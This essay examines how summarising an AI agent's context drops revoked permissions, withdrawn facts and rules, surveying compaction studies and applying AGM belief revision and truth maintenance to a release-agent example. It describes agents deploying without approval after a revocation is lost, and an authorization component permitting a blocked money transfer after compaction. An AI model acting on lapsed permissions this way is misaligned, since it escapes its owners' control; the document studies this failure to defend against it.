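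The release agent deploys wrongly with probability g(1 − w) if it asks by default and 1 − w if it takes silence as permission, where g and w are the probabilities that the grant and the revocation survive summarisation. If each survives a round with probability 0.63, g and w both equal 0.63ⁿ after n rounds.

| Compactions | Revocation survives | Wrong deployment, agent asks by default | Wrong deployment, agent takes silence as permission |
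|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 23% | 37% |
| 2 | 40% | 24% | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 90% |

For the agent that asks by default, the risk of a wrong deployment peaks early and then falls, because the grant eventually disappears too. The risk is much higher if the grant outlasts the revocation. If the agent keeps using the permission, and the grant therefore has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, the chance of a wrong deployment after five rounds is 53 per cent instead of 9.

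The experiment by Zerhoudi and colleagues tested harsher conditions than ordinary use. Halving a text five times leaves 3 per cent of it, whereas a real session adds new material between compactions. The researchers also cut off any output that ran over the limit before counting the rules. And they compressed instruction files, which Claude Code reloads from disk after compaction, so the decline applies to rules that exist only in the conversation. However, the figures may overstate how many rules survived intact, because the automatic count looked for key words. Human annotators found that some rules counted as preserved had lost a qualifier, which in a permission could be its end date.

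Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, observed a slower decline in real working sessions. They had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. This means about 67 per cent of the rules survived the first round and about 93 per cent survived each of the next nine. A likely reason is that the summariser tends to drop some rules more than others, so those disappear early and the rest last longer. If so, the first compaction would matter most for a revocation.

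Salle and colleagues also found that compaction hardly affected how well the agents did their tasks, at least for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to tell. The agents could reread their files to recover what they had been doing, but the rules weren't in any file. A developer who checks only whether the agent still finishes its work would not notice that rules had been lost. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, which include most revocations, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

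### Rules that weaken without compaction

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context because the context has grown long. Gamage studied this in 4,416 trials on 12 models, without compaction (*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, 2026). Each agent read a policy file at turn 2 and investigated a simulated server fault for up to 25 turns. The policy contained three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points.

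Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25, but the model included the required incident number in every response. The data support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade and requirements last. Mistral nearly always obeyed three of the other four prohibitions, while Qwen 3.5 often failed a requirement to end its responses with a certain tag. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any conversation length. The rules also concern only formatting, and Gamage leaves open whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade at the same rate.

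Gamage attributes the decline to attention: the policy has less influence on the next response as text accumulates. Another possible cause is repetition, since each incident number in the history is an example for the model to copy, while an absent bullet point leaves nothing to copy. The experiment can't separate the two causes. If repetition matters, it makes revocations harder to keep in force, because every deployment between turns 12 and 140 is an example of deploying without asking, and at turn 140 the history does not yet contain any examples of asking first.

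A test by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. They gave tools to gpt-oss-120b and let it respond freely to requests covered by six of their constraints.

| What the model saw | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 28% |
| Full history with the constraint in the first message | 73% |
| Summary of that history | 32% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | Almost 100% |

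The model followed the constraint almost perfectly when it came last in the context. Moving it to the start of a long history lowered compliance by about 26 points, and summarising that history lowered it by another 42. Weaker attention and deletion therefore both reduced compliance, and deletion had the larger effect for this model. Chen similarly found no violations by GLM-5.1 when the rule was visible in an uncompressed history, but that history had only 5,900 tokens, too few to rule out weaker attention in long sessions.

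Checking the summary can detect only whether the revocation was deleted. If the revocation is present but has little influence on the agent, the check passes and the agent may still deploy. Turning compaction off wouldn't solve this problem either.

### Recent updates that lose their effect

Of the larger studies, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to withdrawals. It measured what summarisation does to updates in general, and a revocation is an update that should change what the agent does next. The study used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through API calls. One model, MiniMax-M3, did the tasks and wrote the summaries, with a compaction procedure adapted from OpenClaw.

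The researchers stopped the agent at many points and gave it different versions of the same history. In one version, the interactions since the last compaction appeared word for word after the old summary. In another, they were condensed into a new summary. In a third, they were missing. The researchers sampled 24 next actions for each version and compared them with the actions the agent chose when it saw the full history. Their measure of the difference is 0 if the two sets of actions have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

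The distance was 0.149 with the recent interactions word for word, 0.233 with the new summary and 0.289 with neither. Compared with having neither, the exact text reduced the distance by 0.140 and the summary reduced it by 0.056. By this measure, summarising kept only about 40 per cent of the effect that recent events had on the agent's next step.

The agents also acted less effectively. Min and colleagues restarted them from 590 compaction points, with and without the new summary. With the summary, the first action produced an error about 11 percentage points more often, and agents repeated more of their earlier calls. With a context limit of 2,000 tokens, agents that had finished a task stopped in 45 per cent of samples when they had a summary, against 67 per cent with the full history and 77 per cent when the harness had only deleted the oldest turns.

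Deleting old turns did about as well as summarising overall, except at the tightest limit. This is partly because AppWorld keeps its data, so an agent can look up whatever it has forgotten. An agent often can't look up a revocation that was typed into a chat. The result still suggests that recent messages work better in their original form, and many harnesses keep a few of them that way.

Min and colleagues tested updates that came from app results, not from users changing their minds, and couldn't fully determine why the updates lose their effect. The summary may omit them, describe them wrongly, or include them in a form that the agent uses badly. If the form is even part of the cause, a summary could record a revocation accurately and still fail to stop the agent. A sentence such as "the owner raised approvals at turn 140" might have that result, because it reports an event without stating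 the rule now in force.

Agents readily act on instructions in a summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 the agent was carrying out a specific summary entry. After compaction, the agent can't tell which entries record something that happened and which the summariser inferred. An outdated entry such as "may deploy without asking" would look as reliable as any other.

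### How much of the evidence concerns withdrawals

Very little of it does. The table lists the main compaction studies and the newest or largest models each tested.

| Study | What the summary could lose | Withdrawals | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | User constraints | None | gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini |
| Chen | Company rules and safety norms | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
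| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in instruction files | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Salle and colleagues | Task rules and user instructions | No separate figure | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
| Ying and colleagues | Limits on the agent's authority | A stop, in one of 16 tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Min and colleagues | Recent results from apps | None | MiniMax-M3 |

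Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends, but no user in their tests revokes one. The studies that come closer to testing withdrawals are all from November 2026, and each covers only part of the problem.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) compares twelve compaction methods and has an error category called lost resolution. Annotators first list what the agent needs to know, without seeing the summary, and then check the summary against the list. A resolution counts as lost if the agent had settled or rejected a question before compaction and the summary omits this or presents the question as open. The category would include lost revocations, but also forgotten choices between two programming libraries, so its overall rate doesn't show how often revocations are lost.

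*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines refusals in systems where a separate component reads the user's request and decides which actions to permit. In the main example, this component blocks a money transfer. The summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and the component, which now reads the summary, permits it. Unlike a revocation, a refusal does not withdraw permission given earlier. But the same error, recording a forbidden action as one that has not been done yet, could equally affect a revoked deployment.

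The most direct result on facts comes from an experiment with memory stores, described in the overview *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory only added entries did worse than agents with no memory, while agents whose memory revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. This supports recording withdrawals in memory, but the experiment didn't test whether those records survive summarisation.

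*AGIBenchmark* (2026) is a good test of how agents handle corrections, but it doesn't involve compaction. An agent starts work with one version of a fact, such as the wattage of a charger, and learns partway through that it has changed. Each group of tasks includes a control solution that uses the outdated fact and must fail, so an agent can't pass by ignoring the correction. In most of the tasks, the correction arrives before the agent has acted on the old fact, so the benchmark measures whether the agent notices the correction and revises its reasoning, but seldom whether it can repair earlier work. No experiment of this size has measured what happens to a retraction like the one at turn 150 when memory is compacted.

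Most of the compaction studies used models from the first half of 2026 or slightly earlier, and none tested the flagship models that the large developers released in the autumn. Better models may lose fewer rules, but general ability has been a poor guide so far. In CONPACT, GPT-5.4-mini kept far more rules than the open-weight models. In the compression test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 45 per cent of the safety rules after one round, while GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, kept 52 per cent.

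## Giving up a belief without adopting its opposite: AGM belief revision

The experiments so far mostly checked whether a rule was still in the summary. A retraction needs a different check, because the summary should contain less afterwards. When the test team withdraws its load test at turn 150, the agent should stop relying on the figure of 4,000 requests a second, but it isn't obvious what else it should drop. Logicians have studied this question since the 1970s, and their standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

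### From legal codes to beliefs

The theory grew partly out of work on law. *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson, 1981) examines derogation, the removal of a norm from a legal code. Derogation is hard when the code implies the norm without stating it. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two rules: Brasilia is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be in the capital. A new rule then puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The two old rules together imply that the administration must be in Brasilia, so at least one of them must be removed. Logic alone doesn't determine whether to remove the first, the second or both.

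Gärdenfors had meanwhile written general postulates for changes of belief. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) combined the two lines of work and described a broad class of operations for removing a proposition from a theory. In this framework, removing a norm and giving up a belief are formally the same operation.

Revoking a permission resembles derogation, and turn 140, which requires approval before every deployment, is an implicit repeal. Maranhão and colleagues explain that lawyers settle conflicts between old and new rules with principles such as "the later rule prevails" and "the more specific rule prevails", but these two can give different answers. If the owner had allowed only emergency fixes without approval at turn 12 and then written "ask before deploying" at turn 140, the later rule would require the agent to ask before deploying an emergency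 fix, while the more specific rule would let it go ahead. The actual message avoids this conflict because "every" includes emergency fixes, so a summariser that drops the word makes the conflict possible again.

AGM also fits revocations less well than retractions, because a revocation takes effect at a certain moment and AGM does not represent time explicitly. Sven Ove Hansson's *Logic of Belief Revision* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006, revised July 2026) notes that researchers who applied AGM to norms had to modify it extensively. The load test is therefore the better example for what follows.

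### Belief sets and the three operations

AGM represents what an agent believes as a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. If Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of a set A, then K is a belief set when K = Cn(K). The theory defines three operations on K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. Formally, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
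- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

Unlike expansion, which has a single possible result, contraction can have several, because the agent usually also has to choose which to give up of the other sentences that together imply p. The theory therefore sets out six basic postulates that any reasonable contraction should satisfy. In the table, Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths, which follow from no premises.

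| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(K ÷ p) | The result doesn't imply p, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no new beliefs |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ Cn(K), then K ÷ p = K | Giving up something the agent doesn't believe changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Logically equivalent sentences give the same result |
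| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores every earlier belief |

### Withdrawing the load test step by step

Three of the release agent's beliefs matter here:

- f: one server can handle 4,000 requests a second (from the load test)
- d: demand will peak at 6,000 requests a second (from a forecast)
- s: two servers are enough (the agent's own conclusion at turn 34)

The agent also knows the arithmetic, (f & d) → s. Its belief set is therefore K = Cn({f, d, (f & d) → s}), which contains s. At turn 150 it has to compute K ÷ f.

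The standard method, partial meet contraction, starts by finding the largest subsets of K that don't imply f. These are called remainders. Each one allows exactly one situation in which f is false. There are four such situations here because d and s can each be true or false.

| Situation allowed, besides the original one | What the agent would still believe |
|---|---|
| f false, d true, s true | d and s |
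| f false, d true, s false | d, and "f if and only if s" |
| f false, d false, s true | s, and "f if and only if d" |
| f false, d false, s false | "f if and only if d" and "f if and only if s" |

A selection function then picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only what the chosen remainders have in common. Withdrawing a load test gives no reason to doubt the demand forecast, so the agent should pick the first two remainders. They share d and f → s, which gives K ÷ f = Cn({d, f → s}). The agent still expects a peak of 6,000 and knows that two servers would be enough if each could handle 4,000. It no longer believes that each server can handle 4,000, or that two servers are enough.

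Other selections also satisfy all six postulates. If the agent picks only the first remainder, it keeps the plan for two servers even though the plan's only support is gone. If it picks all four, it also loses the forecast. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the operations satisfying the six postulates are exactly the partial meet contractions, so the postulates alone can't rule out either mistake.

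Gärdenfors proposed making this choice by epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature, for example, should usually rank above single observations. When the agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q only if "p or q" ranks higher than p alone. The forecast meets this condition because it supports d independently, so the agent has good reason to believe "f or d" even if it doubts the load test. The plan doesn't meet it, because the agent's only reason to believe "f or s" is f itself.

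The ranking determines which beliefs to give up, but Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain such rankings from users or data. A summariser has no ranking to use unless the conversation shows which beliefs depended on which.

### "Withdrawn" does not mean "false"

Revision and contraction are closely related. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction:

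K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, the agent first gives up the belief that p is false and then adds p. The Harper identity goes the other way:

K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p)

To give up p, the agent keeps those of its current beliefs that it would still hold if it learned that p was false.

If the test team had written "one server cannot handle 4,000 requests a second", the agent would have to revise K by ¬f. Under the Levi identity, it would first compute K ÷ f and then add ¬f, which gives Cn({d, ¬f}). After the actual message at turn 150, the agent believes neither f nor ¬f. By the Harper identity, K ÷ f is the set of beliefs common to K and Cn({d, ¬f}), which is again Cn({d, f → s}).

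A summary that turns "the test team withdrew the load test" into "the service can't handle 4,000 requests a second per server" replaces a contraction with a revision. The agent may then add a third server it doesn't need. Even if 4,000 is too high, the two-server plan still works if each server handles 3,000. The error also affects how the agent treats later evidence. If a new test shows that one server handles 4,200 requests a second, an agent with no opinion can simply add the result. An agent that believes ¬f has to resolve the contradiction by deciding which source to trust, and may reject the sound test.

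The opposite error is also possible. If the team did find that a server fails at 4,000 requests but the summary contains only "load test withdrawn", the agent loses a useful warning.

Formal models of communication also have trouble representing this distinction. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) describe Alice, who believes she locked her office until Bob tells her that the door might be open. She should stop believing that she locked it without concluding that she didn't. In the standard logic of announcements, new information can only rule possibilities out. Belardinelli and Zhang show that a popular extension, which ranks possibilities by plausibility, can't represent Alice's case either, and they propose an operation that adds possibilities back. Most sentences added to a text summary likewise narrow down what may be true, but a retraction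 has to add possibilities back.

### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most debated of the six postulates. In effect, it requires an agent that gives up p to keep the conditional "if p, then q" for every old belief q. This is harmless for f → s, which is simple arithmetic, but Hansson gives two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy where it leads to absurd results.

In the first example, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel. He stops believing she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells him she did have a child. According to the recovery postulate, he should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only source for that was the novel.

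In the second example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. She gives up the belief that he is a criminal, so she must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then she learns that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so recovery restores her belief that he is a mass murderer.

The same thing can happen to the release agent. The withdrawn test was its only evidence about capacity, so it should also stop believing g, that one server can handle 1,000 requests a second. To give up g it must give up f, because a server that can handle 4,000 requests a second can also handle 1,000. Then a quick new test shows that a server can handle 1,500. This implies g, and recovery restores f. The agent now believes the withdrawn figure of 4,000 again, though the new test showed only 1,500. A summary that lists "4,000 per server, pending a new test"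 could produce the same result, since an agent that later sees any new test might take the old figure as confirmed.

Some examples support recovery. A person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it there, seems to return to her earlier beliefs. Likewise, if the test team wrote "ignore our withdrawal, the test was fine", the release agent should get back both the figure and the plan. Recovery also limits what an agent can forget. Without it, the other five postulates would let an agent that gives up one belief forget everything except logical truths.

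Attempts to replace recovery with a weaker postulate have had limited success. One candidate, core-retainment, requires every belief lost in giving up p to have helped in some way to imply p, but for belief sets this implies recovery. Severe withdrawal avoids recovery but makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. Hansson's example is a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but under severe withdrawal at least one of these is impossible. Hansson considers it an open problem to find a plausible contraction for belief sets that doesn't satisfy recovery.

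Makinson defends the recovery postulate by arguing that the counterexamples rely on information about why the person held each belief. The reader believed in Cleopatra's son only because of the novel, and a bare belief set doesn't record that. This is a good defence of recovery for bare belief sets. But an agent that has to withdraw a load test needs to know which beliefs depended on it, so for that agent Makinson's argument is a reason to store more than a belief set.

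### What the agent was told and what it inferred

One way to store more is to use a belief base, a set of sentences that need not include everything they imply. The base contains the beliefs the agent holds independently, and the agent's other beliefs follow from these. A derived belief disappears automatically when the base no longer implies it.

The release agent's base is {f, d, (f & d) → s}. Removing f leaves {d, (f & d) → s}, which doesn't imply s, so the agent drops the plan and keeps the forecast. There is only one remainder this time, so the agent needs no selection function. Recovery also fails, as it should, because if the agent gives up g and loses f with it, adding g back restores only g.

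But the result depends on what the base contains. Suppose the agent has written down its conclusion as a separate item, giving {f, d, (f & d) → s, s}. The two bases imply the same sentences, but removing f from the second leaves s in place. A summary line such as "Plan: two servers" likewise records something the agent inferred as if the agent had been told it, so withdrawing the load test no longer affects the plan.

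Permissions and rules behave the same way. Maranhão and colleagues compare two versions of a criminal code that protects people under 14. In the first, the age limit follows from a definition of legal competence, while the second also states the limit in a separate rule. If lawmakers raise the age in the definition to 16, the limit changes in the first version, but the second still contains the old rule. Similarly, if a project file repeats the owner's permission from turn 12, that copy can remain after the owner revokes the permission.

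The way a summary groups facts also affects what a contraction removes. If a summary merges two findings into "one server handles 4,000 requests and the database backup works", a base contraction that treats this as a single item removes the backup result along with the load figure. Maranhão and colleagues likewise warn that contracting a base sometimes removes too much. Facts are therefore easier to withdraw from a summary that gives each one its own line and marks conclusions as conclusions. A base still doesn't record which facts support a written conclusion. Truth maintenance systems add that record in the form of justifications.

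### Reading the old report again

Contraction removes a belief but leaves no record that it did so. If the agent reopens the old load-test report at turn 230, it believes neither f nor its negation, so nothing in its belief set contradicts the report. AGM then requires K ∗ f = K + f, so the agent simply adds the figure. Recovery restores the plan for two servers as well, so an agent that follows the theory perfectly undoes the whole withdrawal after rereading one file.

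One reply is that the agent has described the input wrongly. At turn 230 it learned that a report from turn 30 states f, not f itself, and it should combine this with the fact that the team later withdrew the report. That is correct, but the contracted belief set doesn't contain the fact of the withdrawal, and under inclusion, contraction can't add it. Hansson mentions this as an objection to inclusion, because people usually give up a belief when they learn something new, and arguably the result should include what they learned.

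The agent could address this by contracting and then expanding with w, the sentence "the test team withdrew the load test at turn 150". Even then, a program that checks memory for contradictions would let f back in. The sentences w and f don't contradict each other, since a withdrawn test can happen to give the right figure. The program would catch the return of a corrected figure, because "4,000" conflicts with "2,500". Retractions are therefore harder to keep in force than corrections, even when the record of the withdrawal survives.

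To keep f out, the agent needs a rule for rejecting some inputs. Under what Hansson calls credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts a sentence only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. The release agent would have to judge credibility by source to reject the figure from the withdrawn report but accept the same figure from a new test. It can do this only if it still has w in memory when the old report turns up, much as a database needs a tombstone when an old copy returns.

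### Tracking more than current beliefs

The basic AGM postulates cover a single change to a single belief set. A long conversation involves many changes, and two agents with the same beliefs may react differently to the next message. Theories of iterated revision therefore also keep an ordering of possible situations, from the most to the least plausible, and update it with each new input. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for this in 1997. Their second is the most relevant to corrections:

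If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q

If an agent learns p and then learns something that contradicts it, the agent should end up believing what it would have believed if it had heard only the second message. Suppose the team first reports 4,000 requests and later corrects this to exactly 2,500. The agent should then also drop the plan for two servers, because it wouldn't have made that plan from the second figure alone. The basic postulates don't guarantee this, because they treat the beliefs after the first report as a fresh starting point.

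The postulate doesn't help with a retraction, because the message at turn 150 contains no sentence q that contradicts the figure. The ordering also doesn't prevent the old report from restoring the figure. It determines the agent's new beliefs only when the input conflicts with the current ones, and after a contraction there is no conflict.

Some theories allow richer inputs. Hansson describes one by Eduardo Fermé and Hans Rott in which the agent accepts a sentence as at least as plausible as some other sentence. An agent could use this to give an old report little weight, but it would first have to recognise that the report had been withdrawn. A plausibility ordering records how firmly the agent believes something, not who said it or whether they took it back. So although iterated revision is a better account of repeated changes of mind, it doesn't replace a record of withdrawals.

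### The postulates as tests of a summary

Three of the postulates each forbid an error that a reader can recognise in a summary.

| Postulate | Error | Example after turn 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The withdrawn claim survives | "Two servers have a combined capacity of 8,000 requests a second" |
| Inclusion | The summary adds a claim that nobody made | "One server can't handle 4,000 requests a second" |
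| Vacuity | A withdrawal removes something it didn't concern | The team withdraws a storage test the agent never used, and the load figure disappears |

Success depends on what the summary implies, so searching for the withdrawn words isn't enough. The example in the table omits the number 4,000 but still gives the agent the same information. A search can also reject a summary that satisfies Success. "The team reported 4,000 at turn 30 and withdrew it at turn 150" contains the number but doesn't assert it.

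Taken strictly, Inclusion would forbid the summary from recording the withdrawal, but the agent needs that record if it sees the old report again. Inclusion should therefore apply to claims about the service, such as its capacity, and not to the record of who said what.

To apply vacuity, a tester has to know what the agent believed before the withdrawal. The same error can affect permissions. For example, the owner might revoke access to a database the agent never had access to, and the summariser might respond by deleting a valid permission for a different database.

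The remaining postulates are less useful. Recovery should not be a requirement, for the reasons Hansson gives. His relevance postulate for belief bases is a better test for needless losses, because it allows removing a sentence only if that sentence helped to imply the withdrawn one. A summary that loses the demand forecast after turn 150 fails this test. An agent that clears its whole memory after any retraction also fails it, even though it passes the tests for success and inclusion.

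Extensionality would require the summariser to treat "disregard the load test" and "the load test no longer counts" alike. Logic can't establish that two English sentences mean the same thing, so a tester has to choose the paraphrases. Summarisers are unlikely to treat paraphrases alike consistently, since a rule's wording affected whether it survived in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

Closure doesn't apply to text. A summary contains a few hundred sentences, not the infinitely many in a belief set, and the model may or may not infer what follows from them. Checking for every consequence also takes a lot of computation. According to Almeida and Casals, AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. A tester can instead check only the consequences that matter for the next action, such as how many servers the agent will order.

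The idealisation fails most clearly for contradictions. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language. But an agent whose summary lists both a permission and its revocation will probably follow one or the other rather than believe everything, and AGM gives no way to predict which. Belief bases handle this better, because two inconsistent bases can still differ, and an agent can repair one by removing its least important items. For a permission and its revocation, choosing which to remove again requires knowing which came later.

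## Withdrawing what was inferred from a withdrawn fact: truth maintenance

A belief base keeps the line "Plan: two servers" after the load test is removed, because it stores no connection between the two. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a program that stores such connections, which he called a truth maintenance system. A second program, the problem solver, draws conclusions and passes each one to the truth maintenance system, together with the statements it rests on. In an AI agent, the language model would be the problem solver and the harness could store the connections. Almeida and Casals regard truth maintenance systems as forerunners of belief bases, but these systems also record the reasons for each conclusion, which belief bases omit.

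### Reasons with two lists

Doyle's system creates a node for each statement and labels it IN if the system currently accepts the statement and OUT otherwise. OUT does not mean false. A statement and its negation can both be OUT, which is the result AGM contraction is meant to produce.

A node is IN only if it has a valid justification. As de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, the simplest kind of justification consists of two lists of nodes, an inlist and an outlist. It is valid when every node on the inlist is IN and every node on the outlist is OUT. The outlist expresses "unless" conditions. A justification with two empty lists is always valid, and the system uses it for premises, which need no support.

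The release agent could accept the load figure because the test team reported it, unless the team has withdrawn the test:

| Node | Inlist | Outlist | Before turn 150 | After turn 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r: the test team reported 4,000 requests a second | empty | empty | IN | IN |
| d: demand will peak at 6,000 | empty | empty | IN | IN |
| w: the test team withdrew the load test | empty, from turn 150 | empty, from turn 150 | OUT | IN |
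| f: one server can handle 4,000 | r | w | IN | OUT |
| s: two servers are enough | f, d | empty | IN | OUT |

Before turn 150, w has no justification, so it is OUT. The withdrawal gives w a justification, which invalidates the only justification for f, and s then loses its support too. The forecast stays IN because it never depended on the test. The agent doesn't need to rank its beliefs to get this result, since the justifications determine it.

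The outlist also handles the old report that the agent reopens at turn 230. The report confirms only r, which is already IN, and w still blocks f. If a quick new test shows that a server can handle 1,500 requests, the belief that it can handle 1,000 gets its own justification and f stays OUT. This avoids the problem with the recovery postulate.

A conclusion can have several justifications, and it is IN as long as at least one is valid. Suppose the hosting company has measured 3,500 requests a second per server for this service, so two servers can handle 7,000. The agent can add a second justification for s that rests on this measurement and the forecast. After turn 150, f goes OUT but s stays IN. If the test team later announces that its test was fine after all, the harness removes the justification for w, and f becomes IN again without the agent repeating any calculation.

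### Relabelling and circular support

To relabel a network like this one, the system first sets aside f and every node whose support depends on it. It then looks for justifications that are valid given only the remaining nodes, labels the nodes they support IN, and repeats this until it finds no more. It labels the nodes still set aside OUT.

Setting the nodes aside first prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the agent writes an order form for two servers because of its plan. It later opens the form and records it as another reason to think two servers are enough. The plan and the form now support each other. A program that only checked whether each node had some valid justification would keep both after the load test was withdrawn. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, prevents this by requiring well-founded support: every IN node needs a finite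 argument that starts from premises and uses no node before establishing it. Agents that reread their own notes are especially prone to such circles.

Doyle came to prefer the name "reason maintenance", because the program only makes the labels fit the justifications and doesn't check truth or logical consistency. If the harness stores "may deploy without asking" and "needs approval for every deployment" as two premises, both stay IN. The revocation takes effect only if the agent records that the permission holds unless the approval rule does. Since the message at turn 140 doesn't mention the earlier permission, the language model has to detect the conflict before the program can withdraw the permission.

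Outlists can also give a network several valid labellings or none. For example, the rules "use the eastern data centre unless we use the western one" and "use the western data centre unless we use the eastern one" together allow two. Doyle could check a proposed labelling in time that grows with the cube of the number of possible elements, but he didn't know whether a program could always construct one in polynomial time. An agent that puts only withdrawals on its outlists avoids this difficulty, as long as no withdrawal depends on the belief it withdraws.

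### Labels made of assumptions

Doyle's labels describe one state of belief at a time. The system has to switch states and relabel its nodes to find out what would follow if the load test were sound after all. De Kleer wanted to compare these alternatives side by side, so his version labels each node with the sets of assumptions it follows from, which he calls environments.

Let L be the assumption that the release agent may rely on the load test, M that it may rely on the forecast, and V that it may rely on the hosting company's measurement.

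| Node | Label |
|---|---|
| One server can handle 4,000 | {L} |
| Demand will peak at 6,000 | {M} |
| Two servers are enough | {L, M}, {V, M} |

To compute a conclusion's label, the system takes one environment from each statement the conclusion depends on and forms their union. It does this for every combination and every justification, then deletes any set that contains a smaller one in the same label. To check whether the plan is still supported without the load test, the harness only has to look for an environment that doesn't contain L, and it finds {V, M}.

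The system records contradictory sets as "nogoods" and removes every environment that contains a nogood. Suppose a second test, T, gives exactly 2,500 requests a second. L and T can't both hold, so {L, T} is a nogood. The agent doesn't have to decide yet which test is wrong. While it waits for the test team to explain, it can still work out that two servers are enough under {L, M} and that it needs three under {T, M}.

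To make a conclusion retractable, de Kleer includes an extra assumption in its justification from the start, then contradicts that assumption to retract the conclusion. Here that assumption is L. Contradicting L doesn't assert that the figure of 4,000 is false, because de Kleer distinguishes an assumption, which is a decision to assume something, from the thing assumed. But undoing a recorded contradiction can take a great deal of computation, since the system may have to restore other nogoods and revise every label. So if the test team might reinstate its test, the harness should leave L out of the agent's current assumptions instead of recording {L} as contradictory.

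With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so in the worst case the number the system must construct grows exponentially. De Kleer wanted the method to work with 1,000 assumptions, and he expected it to construct only a tiny fraction of the possible environments except in problems that have an exponential number of solutions. But such problems can be easy to write down. If a release plan depends on 20 facts and each fact has two independent sources, 41 justifications describe the situation, but the plan's label contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 environments. A system like Doyle's stores the same 41 justifications and one label per node, so it is the better choice for an agent that only needs to know what it may rely on now.

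Both designs require the problem solver to recognise when two statements are the same. De Kleer calls it crucial that such statements share a node. If the agent files the reopened report as a new document with its own justification for f, the withdrawn figure returns. A program that compares document identifiers may prevent this for an exact copy, but a colleague's email that quotes the figure is harder to recognise.

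### Conclusions without their reasons

If the test team withdraws its result only after compaction, the summary may list the plan for two servers without the load test that supported it. In Doyle's terms, the summariser has then turned a conclusion into a premise. Both of the plan's lists are empty, so no retraction can change its label.

A prompt that asks for the current state and the next steps encourages a summary that keeps the plan but drops the reasons for it, because the plan is part of the current state while the reasons look like history. Dropping them does no visible harm until somebody withdraws one of the facts behind the plan, possibly several compactions later.

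*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the source, object, version and reason behind each claim, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unfinished. A line such as "two servers are enough, from the load test (turn 30) and the demand forecast" is about ten words longer than the plan alone. If the agent also has the hosting company's measurement, the line has to mention it. Otherwise, the agent will give up a plan it could have kept.

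### Forty turns behind one note

A harness can record sources without the model's help by noting which turns it summarised. Suppose it summarises turns 11 to 50 in a single note. The note contains the load figure, the plan for two servers, the location of the release checklist, and a rule against deploying on Fridays. At turn 150 the test team withdraws the report from turn 30.

If the note has one justification with all forty turns on its inlist, losing turn 30 makes the whole note OUT, including the Friday rule. If each turn is a separate justification, the other 39 keep the whole note IN, including the withdrawn figure. The record is accurate in both cases, but it can't represent which lines depend on turn 30.

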